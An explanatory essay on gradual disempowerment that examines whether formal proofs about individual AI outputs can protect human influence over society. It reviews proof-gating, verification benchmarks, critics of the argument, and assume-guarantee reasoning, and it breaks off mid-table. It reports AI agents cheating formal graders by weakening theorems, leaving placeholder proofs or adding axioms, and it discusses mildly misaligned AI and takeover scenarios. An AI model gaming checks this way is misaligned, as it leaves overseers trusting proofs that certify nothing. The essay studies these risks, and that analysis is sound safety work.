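# Gradual disempowerment and the limits of proving AI outputs safe one at a time

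## What a proof-gated AI output guarantees

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as people hand one task after another to AI systems, without any system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* and argue that methods for making individual AI systems do what their designers intend will not be enough to prevent it. Proof-gating is a proposal for controlling powerful AI that comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Under proof-gating, nobody releases or acts on an AI system's output until a checking program has accepted a proof that the output meets a precise written standard. Whether a society that gated all its important AI outputs in this way could still gradually lose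 its influence depends on what a single accepted proof guarantees. If it could, the same guarantee affects whether someone might prove a property of the society as a whole that would rule out this loss.

### How the gate works

A general definition comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They describe a family of designs that surround an AI system with three components. An output passes through them roughly as follows:

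1. The AI system proposes an output, such as a piece of code, a DNA sequence for a laboratory to synthesise, or a decision on someone's application. The system can be an opaque neural network, and the gate assumes nothing about its motives.
2. A world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment, predicts what could happen if someone acts on the output.
3. A specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
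4. A verifier checks a proof that the output meets the specification, given the world model. If the proof is valid, the output goes ahead. If it is not, nothing happens.

In the formal definition, the world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could come next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is within a permitted range. For example, if ψ is the probability of an accident, the range might be zero to one in a million. A full proof is the special case in which the verifier establishes that the probability of failure is exactly zero.

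The quantity that the verifier computes depends on *m*, so the guarantee is always relative to *m*. Any conclusion about the real world also requires the assumption that *m* describes it well enough, which the proof cannot establish.

The formal definition concerns a whole policy, but Dalrymple and colleagues also require the verifier to approve any output before it reaches the world, which they treat as a core feature of their approach. They point out that operators can make verification easier by approving an AI system for a limited period and then requiring fresh approval, since each proof then covers less of the future.

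### Finding a proof and checking one

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that nobody has to judge a powerful AI system's proofs, even if they are too long or strange for any person to follow, because a simple program can check them. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^90 strings of length 300. Checking a proof means going through it once and confirming each step. Metamath, a system for machine-checked mathematics, has a verifier written in 300 lines of Python, which a competent programmer could read in an afternoon. The verifier's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

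The gap between the two tasks can be very large. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions. In dimension 8, it started from a plan that people had prepared. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Hardly anyone will read those 200,000 lines, and nobody needs to read them to trust the theorem, because Lean's small core, the kernel, checks every step.

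People still have to trust the checker and the statement. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let the AI system write the code and the proof but never the checker, and they want humans to control the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) lists exactly what must be trusted once Lean has accepted a proof: the statement, which nobody may alter after the search begins; the axioms the proof may assume; and the kernel.

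An AI agent with access to the proof file can cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a placeholder where the proof should be, or adding a convenient axiom. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole software repositories. Of the specifications that the strongest agent left unproved, 14 percent were ones where the grader had rejected its attempt as cheating. I count this in favour of the gate because the grader caught these attempts, but it also means that the small checker works only as part of a larger system that somebody has to build carefully.

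### Outputs and outcomes

A proof can be about an output itself or about its effects. For example, a small program might reverse the digits of a whole number and return 0 when the result is too large to store. Whether it does this correctly for every permitted input depends on its text and the rules of the programming language, not on who will use it or why. A property is local if someone can decide whether it holds by looking at one output or one AI system.

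Whether a DNA sequence is safe to synthesise is a much harder question. The output is a string of letters, but any harm comes from what the molecule does inside a body, so the proof needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify only how inputs relate to outputs, while people often want assurance about how inputs relate to outcomes.

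No model of a body or a street will be exact. The definition requires only that the model cover all the future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. A model overapproximates soundly when the futures it allows include every future that could really occur, along with any number of impossible ones. If the specification holds in every future the model allows, it also holds in every future that could really occur, so this kind of imprecision does not undermine the conclusion.

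Suppose a driverless car approaches a pedestrian whose movements nobody can predict. The model need only assume that she moves in any direction at up to three metres per second. After two seconds she is somewhere within a six-metre radius of where she stood, and if the car stops before it reaches that circle, she is safe whatever she does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour in general this way. Each person has a set of possible behaviours, and a verifier must confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. But if the modeller had capped the pedestrian's speed at 1.5 metres per second and she breaks into a run, the car may hit her even though the proof is still valid.

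A more cautious model allows more futures, so fewer useful claims hold in all of them. If a car's model let pedestrians appear anywhere at any moment, the car would never drive, because no trip would be safe in every future the model allows.

The guarantee also weakens over long time spans. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*, according to a simple calculation in the same paper. With ε at 0.1 percent, that lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 1,000. At that point the proof no longer rules out failure, though failure may still be unlikely. This is a real drawback if the feared process takes decades.

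### A benefits office with a gate

In a hypothetical city, a benefits office pays housing support. Caseworkers used to decide the claims, but now an AI system does, and the payment software acts on a decision only if it carries a proof that the decision follows the written rules. Someone has translated the rules into a formal language. They calculate an amount from a claimant's income, rent, household size and length of residence. City law forbids any use of nationality or medical history.

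When the verifier accepts the proof for one claim, the city knows that the amount is what the formal rules yield for the record on file. If the rules allow only one amount, the city also knows that the forbidden data did not affect it, because anyone applying the rules to the permitted fields would have reached the same figure.

Discretion complicates this. Suppose a rule allows a hardship payment of up to $500 a month. A system that gives $500 to citizens and $100 to foreigners stays within the limit in every case. To exclude that, the specification has to compare cases and require the same decision for any two records that differ only in nationality. Computer scientists call this type of requirement a hyperproperty, and the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for it. It is still a local property, because one can check it by examining only the program that makes the decisions.

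These are substantial guarantees, and an office full of conscientious caseworkers could not match them. The city could also prove some things about consequences, such as that payments will continue until the appeal deadline has passed, whatever the claimant does. The claimant might appeal, ignore the letter or move away, and a model can include all of these because the office controls the payment software. But the city could not prove that no family will lose its home because of a refusal. A model that allows for everything a landlord might do includes eviction, so the proof fails, and a model that leaves eviction out is unsound.

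An accepted proof also leaves a good deal open:

- *Whether the record is true.* If the income figure on file is wrong, the proof certifies a correct application of the rules to a wrong figure.
- *Whether the formal rules match the ordinance.* The verifier compares the decision with the formal version only.
- *Whether the rules are good.* Harsh rules are as easy to verify as generous ones. A rule that counts length of residence may also disadvantage foreigners without any reference to nationality.
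- *Who can change the rules.* The verifier accepts proofs against whichever specification someone has installed.
- *Whether any official still understands them.* Nobody in the office has to be able to decide a claim by hand for the gate to work. That nobody needs to follow the proofs is a large part of what makes the gate practical in the first place.

Advocates address the last few of these. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's own criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They count democratic oversight among the benefits of their approach because outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, but not the inside of a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", secure hardware that would let people change other rules only by a specified procedure, such as a vote. With this hardware, the city could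 establish that a rule change went through the required vote. I think both points are right, and a readable rulebook and a protected voting procedure are worth having. But a proof attached to a housing claim can't establish whether residents actually read the rulebook or have any real alternative when they vote.

### How far verified software has come

The best evidence on feasibility comes from software. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write a program and a proof that it meets its specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. On most tasks, each model had five attempts, with error messages to guide its corrections. Part of the gap is probably because Dafny and Verus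 pass much of the work to automated solvers, while Lean requires a more explicit proof. The mix of tasks also differed. On the easier job of proving existing Dafny code correct, success rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Rust, appeared in May 2026. In the original tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable proof for 13.95 percent of the problems at the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

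The two results are not directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one try in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean with purpose-built tools and could submit each proof up to 40 times, though it needed only one submission for 71 percent of them. The Opus 5.5 result comes from employees of Asymptotic, the company that makes the tool. They also had to restate every specification before translating it into Lean. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restatements, and the rest relied on review by an AI agent, which covered only a sample in some groups. Even so, I think finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle for short, self-contained programs that already have a specification.

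AI systems still fail on many larger and harder tasks. Ganguly and colleagues built a system that resolves all 189 tasks in an established benchmark by proving or refuting each statement, but on a sample of 2,000 statements from their own harder set, it proved only 52.7 percent within half an hour each. The strongest agent that Ye and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 repositories. Across all agents, the specifications that failed most often, at 47.1 percent, required an output to account for every relevant input. An agent cannot prove such a claim by going through the cases of a single call. Newer models have come out since the test and would probably do better.

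When proofs are easy to produce, mistakes in the specification also matter more. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that pairs plain-language descriptions of small programs with human-written formal specifications. It found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 13 further entries, the plain-language description had more than one defensible reading. On entries with sound premises, the best AI system went from description to verified program up to 96.2 percent of the time. A housing ordinance is longer and vaguer than these programming exercises of a few lines, so the city should expect some of its valid proofs to certify the wrong rule.

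Verified software is in use, though not yet on a large scale. The classic case is seL4, an operating-system kernel built and proved correct with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". Asymptotic has applied its tool to code for the Solana blockchain since June 2026. Tegmark said in his talk that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal.

All of these proofs are about programs, and verifying effects on a society is still an aspiration. Dalrymple and colleagues list stabilising the climate among their examples, but as an ambitious one that nobody has realised. They also accept that modellers may be unable to build an accurate enough model of something like the world economy by hand, and that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as a sensor. Tegmark and Omohundro list "provably compliant governance" as an open challenge. A city with precise enough rules could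 try today to attach a proof to each decision its benefits office makes. But to prove that the office leaves residents with a say in how their city treats them, it would need a model of the city and a specification of what having a say means, and it doesn't have them.

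## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

Residents influence how a city treats them partly by voting and partly because the city cannot run unless they pay its taxes, staff its offices and choose to follow its rules. The argument for gradual disempowerment concerns what happens to both kinds of influence once AI systems can do the work people do now. Kulveit and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference in July 2025 in a position paper, a format for defending a view. The paper supports the argument with history, economics and reasoning about incentives, and reports no experiments.

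### The six claims

Five of the paper's six claims serve as premises and the last is the conclusion. In paraphrase:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human choices, such as voting and buying, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
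3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If they drift together, humanity will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may never get it back.

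The premises make the conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it. Human influence could fall a long way and then stop falling, or people could take back the influence they had handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets that standard. Most of the disagreement about the argument is over how a fall in influence would become a permanent loss.

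### Why institutions serve people now

Voting and buying are forms of explicit control, since a voter can help remove a mayor and a customer can stop buying a product. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's need for people, which forces it to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative even if nobody demands it. An army needs soldiers who will fight, and a tax office needs citizens who earn something to tax. Officials can also refuse a cruel order, leak it to the press or carry it out very slowly. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them because no large society has ever been without it.

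Explicit control also depends on implicit alignment. A government that ignores an election result can expect strikes and unpaid taxes, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work of the strikers, taxpayers and soldiers, the law could still require elections, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a historical version of this premise in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that liberal democracy spread through competition between states, because states that schooled their people and gave them a share in government became richer and stronger in war. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Mass democracy and industrialisation did arrive at roughly the same time, but that timing is also consistent with other explanations. Reformers also persuaded people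 that they deserved a vote, and if persuasion was a major cause of democracy's spread, democracy may survive the loss of its economic usefulness better than Duvenaud expects.

One objection is that institutions don't serve people very well to begin with. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) analysed 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of American citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other political scientists dispute their interpretation. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions respond to people to some degree and could come to respond less, not that they are just. If institutions already respond poorly, people would have less influence to lose, but also weaker institutions with which to defend it.

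### The economy, the state and culture

Most people earn their income by working and spend it on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. Earlier machines took over some tasks, and workers moved to others. The concern is that AI could eventually do almost all tasks at lower cost, including the ones workers would otherwise move to. Wages would then shrink as a share of total income, and household spending as a share of total demand. People would also make fewer of the decisions about what to build and where to invest. Their role in the economy could start to decline before AI is able to replace them. If students expect AI to do most accounting in ten years, fewer of them will train as accountants, and employers will have fewer good people to choose from.

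*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that people may at first compete with teams of humans and AI rather than with autonomous AI. If the work of these teams systematically expresses different values from the work of people alone, but the teams win because they are faster, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values even while people remain involved in all of it. This is a conjecture about where current patterns could lead, and the study did not observe it happening across an economy.

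The closest existing comparison for the state is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from selling a resource such as oil and relatively little from taxing its citizens. Its rulers have less need to bargain with the population, and many such states are undemocratic. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could be in a similar position. It might need people even less, because an oil state still relies on human police officers, soldiers and clerks.

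Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests that established democracies could handle AI revenue better than the average oil state has handled oil revenue. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens and relying on their work, so its experience doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither their taxes nor their work.

Duvenaud expects voters to like the early stages, because politicians who take advice from AI will do their jobs better and people will feel better represented. He told Wiblin that candidates will also promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but that competition with other countries will leave them without workable policies for doing so. He also expects governments to restrict protest. He thinks a state can tolerate some blocked roads when most people have to be at work, but not if 30 or 40 percent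 of the population had nothing but free time. Wiblin noted a tension in the idea that people would lose their political freedom because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed and added that governments would no longer need people to move about freely for work.

The mechanism in culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has somewhat limited how harmful a successful idea could be. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, almost died out. If AI systems write, select and pass on most cultural material, an idea could spread widely even though it damages the people who adopt it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay sceptical of much of the argument, accepts that this constraint on culture would disappear.

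The essay objects that even though AI systems may produce most culture, producers will have to please humans if humans still have the money. It adds that people who choose material that helps them flourish will visibly do better, and others will copy them. But culture also shapes what people want. A company that supplies someone's news, entertainment and conversation from childhood helps form the preferences it responds to. The essay does not present its objection as conclusive, and this part of the debate seems unresolved.

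When one of these systems fails, people usually turn to another. The state regulates companies, voters discipline the state, and the press informs voters. The premise about mutual reinforcement is that AI could weaken all of these remedies at once. A company that replaces staff with AI can spend some of the savings lobbying for looser rules, which let it replace more. If the public gets its news through the same company's products, many voters may never hear complaints about the rules.

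Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live. Duvenaud thinks the relative form could last a long time and be comfortable, with cheap goods and excellent services. In his account, the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. He imagines perhaps ten or a hundred people living well on an acre of land, whom others by then regard as criminally decadent because the same acre could power millions of digital minds.

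### Growth without a decision

This can happen without anyone wanting a society run by AI. Companies that delegate to AI may outgrow those that don't, a process called competitive selection. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this could work, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose some firms have handed most of their work to AI, and at the start they produce 1 percent of an economy's output. They grow by 20 percent a year, while all other firms grow by 2 percent. No firm ever changes its policy. After *t* years, the delegating firms' share of output is

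0.01 × 1.2^*t* / (0.01 × 1.2^*t* + 0.99 × 1.02^*t*).

| Years passed | Delegating firms' share of output | Output of all other firms (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 5% | 122 |
| 20 | 21% | 149 |
| 29 | 53% | 178 |
| 40 | 87% | 221 |

The delegating firms are run mostly by AI. Hardly anyone would notice them for the first ten years, but in year 29 they pass half of total output. The other firms grow every year, and by year 29 they produce 78 percent more than they did at the start. Nobody in this economy decided that the delegating firms should produce most of its output.

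The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the delegating firms grew by 5 percent a year, they would need about 159 years to reach half. Growth of 20 percent for three decades would be extraordinary for a whole sector, and the argument holds only if AI makes something like it possible. In a real economy, other firms would speed up the change by copying the successful ones, while regulation or customers who prefer to deal with a person would slow it down.

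The model also leaves out ownership. If the same people own shares in both kinds of firm, they own the same fraction of the economy in year 29 as at the start.

### Would the owners keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this conclusion. It agrees that people would stop earning wages, but expects the income to go to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI do all the work without supervision, but not to let it keep the profits. Even if AI systems did earn wages, cheap copying could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever remained.

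The essay applies the same reasoning to the state. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies would have every reason to keep competition between them from leaving them all without control, and they are few enough to make an agreement. Much of this depends on whether they have AI advisers that truthfully serve their interests. If they do, the expected outcome is that influence shifts from most people to a small group. The essay puts the chance that all humans lose power, even though developers have made AI do what they intend, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a guess in what the author calls rough notes.

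Duvenaud answers that owning something does not guarantee control over it. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and saw industry growing around them, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once claimed absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He thinks human owners of an economy they neither run nor understand would be in a similarly weak position, and that others might eventually stop respecting their property rights.

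One good economic reason to take this argument seriously is that property rights exist because a state enforces them. Today most people can survive a failure of enforcement, since a worker who loses her savings still has her wages. A person who lives entirely on dividends would have nothing to fall back on, so her income would depend on the continued goodwill of whoever ran the courts and the police. If AI systems ran both, owners would depend on institutions in which they did none of the work.

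The historical examples are weaker. England executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, and France executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to those who refused. The decline of monarchy therefore supports the fear that someone will seize power by force at least as much as the fear that people will lose it gradually. The aristocrats also lost power to other people, who wanted wealth and status for themselves. AI systems that do what their owners intend may have no such ambitions.

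Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on collecting a small rent forever. That is a significant concession, but it concerns income rather than influence. People could receive a generous dividend from an economy and still be disempowered in the relative sense if they had no real power over its decisions.

The objection succeeds against the claim that humanity as a whole will lose its influence, because the paper does not explain convincingly how the few people at the top would lose theirs. But it does not refute most of the earlier premises, and the outcome it predicts is not reassuring. It may make little difference to a resident who owns little and has no work to withhold whether decisions come from an AI system that nobody directs or from one that serves a few hundred shareholders.

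### The missing scenario

Some critics would be easier to persuade if they could see the steps by which humans would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the discussion is too abstract, and asks how these pressures would lead the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies to lose their power. It calls for specific examples of harmful actions that competitors would have strong incentives to take, and some estimate of how strong those incentives are compared with the leaders' interest in keeping control.

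The essay then tries to build such a scenario. About twenty companies develop the leading AI systems, several regions have their own, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them into products. The systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve human interests either, and whoever uses them most gains an advantage. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some say an AI system's preferences deserve a share of resources, and others say they don't care what happens in twenty years. Customers come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. People who object deploy less AI, start fewer companies and control a smaller share of the economy each year.

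The author found this version more convincing than expected. It is the best available attempt to describe the middle of the process, but it assumes that AI systems are at least mildly misaligned. Duvenaud, however, argues that humans could lose control even if every system followed its instructions. In his story about the acre of land, he describes the end vividly but says little about how the landowners' legal and political protections would have failed by then.

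He expects society to go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then suffer an alignment failure or a faster takeover, which he considers more likely than the pure form of the process. His estimate of a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100 should therefore not be read as the probability of gradual disempowerment alone.

### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) challenged, on sociological grounds, the premise that failures in one part of society make the others worse. Jedlička points out that all the feedback in the scenario strengthens the risk. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers and barely discuss a revolt, because they assume that AI-assisted security forces would contain it.

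Jedlička expects more trouble than that because of historical precedent. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on its use. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside.

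He also expects different societies to take different paths, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment looks unlikely to him. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. People who believe that a dramatic change is coming may also act early enough to alter it, so predicting gradual disempowerment could help to prevent it. Jedlička calls such a break in social behaviour, which can come before the technology that people fear, a "social singularity".

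He is right that the original argument should account more fully for resistance, which makes a smooth decline less plausible. But resistance may not succeed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines remained in use. The screenwriters did win limits on AI in their contract, but by withholding work that the studios needed, which is the kind of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. If both arguments are right, organised resistance has its best chance of success while employers and governments still need people.

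Differences between regions could also support either side. A cautious region might show that people can keep their influence and still prosper. But if less cautious regions grew much faster, the same arithmetic that applies to the two groups of firms would shrink the cautious region's share of world output, even if its citizens stayed in charge at home.

Jedlička does not claim to have refuted the argument. He uses historical analogies to identify recurring patterns and does not expect AI to repeat any particular historical case. He grants that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that society could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest interrupts it. He has not specified when each social mechanism would be strong enough to change the outcome, so his critique widens the range of plausible futures without giving their probabilities.

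*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic for the simpler reason that slow problems leave time to respond. People will understand the process much better once it has begun, and they can use powerful AI to help them. If everyone were about to lose their influence, they would all have a reason to stop it. The essay concludes that work on sudden takeovers and coups is more urgent, because it may be too late to act once those dangers are obvious.

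The main reply is that the ability to respond may itself decline. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen inside public institutions. Visible crises absorb money and staff. Analysts who could have worked on long-term risks move to emergency work or leave, and the institution delegates more of its judgement to AI. Eventually nobody is left who can contest the AI's recommendations, although elections continue and legislatures still pass budgets.

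The hypothetical benefits office could easily go this way. After fifteen years of automated decisions, it might employ no one who has ever decided a claim. The city could still hire and train new caseworkers, but it would have to pay for them while the automated system was working well, and a council under budget pressure might never do it.

Sahoo goes further and says that recovery becomes "structurally infeasible". In his simulation, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they adopt safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers follow from equations he chose, and no data from real institutions support them. Organisations do rebuild lost skills when they have a strong enough reason, so the more defensible claim is that delay makes recovery harder.

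Climate change suggests a middle position. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels as a technology whose long-term harm became clear only after societies depended on it. Scientists then warned about the harm for decades, and governments responded slowly and incompletely. A gradual process gives people time to act, but many may have strong reasons to delay.

### Evidence from 2026

Data on how much work people hand over to AI are mainly relevant to the premise that society will come to depend less on human labour and thought. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

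That is very fast delegation in a field that affects how soon AI could take over other work. But the company measured itself and used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise the work Claude leads. An AI developer is also far from a typical employer, since its staff know the technology unusually well and have a commercial interest in using it.

Figures for the wider economy are less dramatic. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, on a question whose form did not change, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and Alex Tabarrok (August 2026), in *AI and Employment*. The increase suggests that businesses are adopting AI, unlike the firms in the model, which keep their policies fixed. But the share includes both companies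 that draft the occasional email with AI and companies that have automated a whole department.

Evidence on employment is harder to interpret. In an August 2026 update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but did not find that AI had displaced workers across the economy. Economists dispute how much of the employment gap AI caused. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom also hurt young people in some of the same occupations, such as software development.

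These three sources measure delegation or displacement, not a loss of human influence. Anthropic's researchers may have more control over their results than they did in February, because they can run more experiments. A young programmer who can't find work has lost income and perhaps some bargaining power, but she can still vote, and a government that fears her vote may respond. To detect disempowerment, we would need to know whether companies and governments still change course when people object, and whether people could take the work back if they chose to. Kulveit and colleagues propose some indicators of influence, but we can't determine either of these things from the 2026 adoption and employment figures.

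## Why proofs about single outputs do not add up to a proof about society

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose influence over society, and large social systems could drift away from human interests, even while each AI system follows its local specification. They don't prove this, but the reasoning behind the warning is simple, and it shows what would have to change for proofs about single outputs to protect a society.

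Suppose a country has accepted proofs for *n* outputs, which meet the specifications φ₁ to φₙ. Let *W* be the world model, and let Φ be a property of the society as a whole, such as people's keeping a certain amount of influence. The proofs establish Φ only if

*W* and φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φₙ together entail Φ.

This entailment condition means that Φ holds in every history the world model allows where every output meets its specification. If people lose their influence in even one such history, the proofs do not rule out the loss. More proofs of the same kind don't help, and neither does checking the existing ones more carefully.

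Some properties meet the condition easily. If each proof shows that a DNA sequence is not on a list of known pathogens, no approved sequence is on the list. The same reasoning works for any property that each output can have on its own, and many of the dangers that advocates of proof-gating worry about can be described this way. Spending limits also add up. If each of ten departments provably spends at most $1 million, together they spend at most $10 million.

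It is harder to prove that people keep their influence, because ordinary specifications don't mention it. An accepted proof at a benefits office shows that a payment follows the housing rules. Even a million such proofs don't show whether residents can change those rules.

### Building a system proof from component proofs

Engineers often face a version of this problem, since a large system can be far harder to check than its parts. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) explain that checking the parts is enough when each component satisfies its own specification and the component specifications together imply the system's specification. But they point out that a component will rarely satisfy its specification in every environment. For example, a car's automatic braking controller can prevent a collision only if the sensors report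 the obstacle.

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed a solution in 1985. As *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) explains it, each component assumes some good behaviour from the rest of the system and guarantees its own good behaviour in return. This is assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives the basic rule for two components, *M*₁ and *M*₂, and a desired property *P*. Someone has to find an assumption *A* for which two things are true:

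- *M*₁ satisfies *P* in any environment that behaves as *A* allows.
- *M*₂ never does anything that *A* does not allow.

It follows that *M*₁ and *M*₂ satisfy *P* when they run together.

In the hypothetical city, *M*₁ could be the benefits software and *M*₂ everything else. *P* could be that every claimant who receives a wrong decision gets it corrected within a year. A suitable assumption might be that a competent tribunal hears every appeal within six months. Verifying that the software forwards appeals and carries out rulings is a normal task, but showing that the rest of the city meets the assumption requires a proof about judges, budgets and whatever the council might do to either.

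Choosing the assumption is difficult. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) identifies finding small enough assumptions as the main challenge in automating the method. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) states that, for a component with finitely many states, an algorithm can construct the weakest sufficient assumption, the one that demands the least from the environment. The city could therefore find out, in principle, exactly what its benefits software needs from everyone else. It would still have to prove that everyone else provides it, and there is no formal specification of how landlords and voters behave on which to base that proof.

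Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem. They want to break the proof for a large AI system into proofs about its components, but many AI components have no formal specification, so they point to methods for inferring contracts between components automatically. They also observe that a requirement is sometimes easier to write for the whole system than for its parts. For example, a collision is easy to define, but nobody can define precisely what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The opposite seems true of human influence, because the rules for a housing payment are fairly clear but it is unclear what it means for residents to have a say.

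Separate proofs can also fail when each institution relies on people the other replaces. Suppose the benefits office proves that automation is harmless, assuming human judges will catch its mistakes. The tribunal then proves that it can safely automate its own work, assuming experienced caseworkers will notice a bad ruling. Each proof is valid given its assumption, but once both institutions have automated, both assumptions are false.

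The basic rule does not allow this circular argument, because someone must establish what *M*₂ does without relying on *M*₁. More elaborate rules allow components to depend on each other, as long as what each guarantees next depends only on what the other has done so far. In Capucci and Myers's version, a component that starts in a safe state and receives acceptable inputs must still be in a safe state one step later. A separate check of the connections then confirms that the components' guarantees provide the inputs each one assumed. In the city, nobody checks the connections, because that is neither the office's job nor the tribunal's. Much of gradual disempowerment could happen this way, with each institution relying on human judgement that it expects some other institution to preserve.

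### A thousand decisions

A model with invented numbers, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how the entailment condition can fail even when nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose people make all 1,000 kinds of public decision in a country, from issuing fishing licences to setting interest rates. Each year, agencies delegate to AI systems 10 percent of the kinds that people still make. An agency may delegate a kind of decision only after a verifier has accepted a proof that the change will not harm anyone the decision affects, meaning that the AI system's decisions will be at least as accurate, quick and cheap as before, and everyone can still appeal. Every proof is valid and the world model is correct. After *t* years, people make about 1,000 × 0.9^*t* kinds of decision.

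| Year | Kinds of decision people make | The same, with a floor of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
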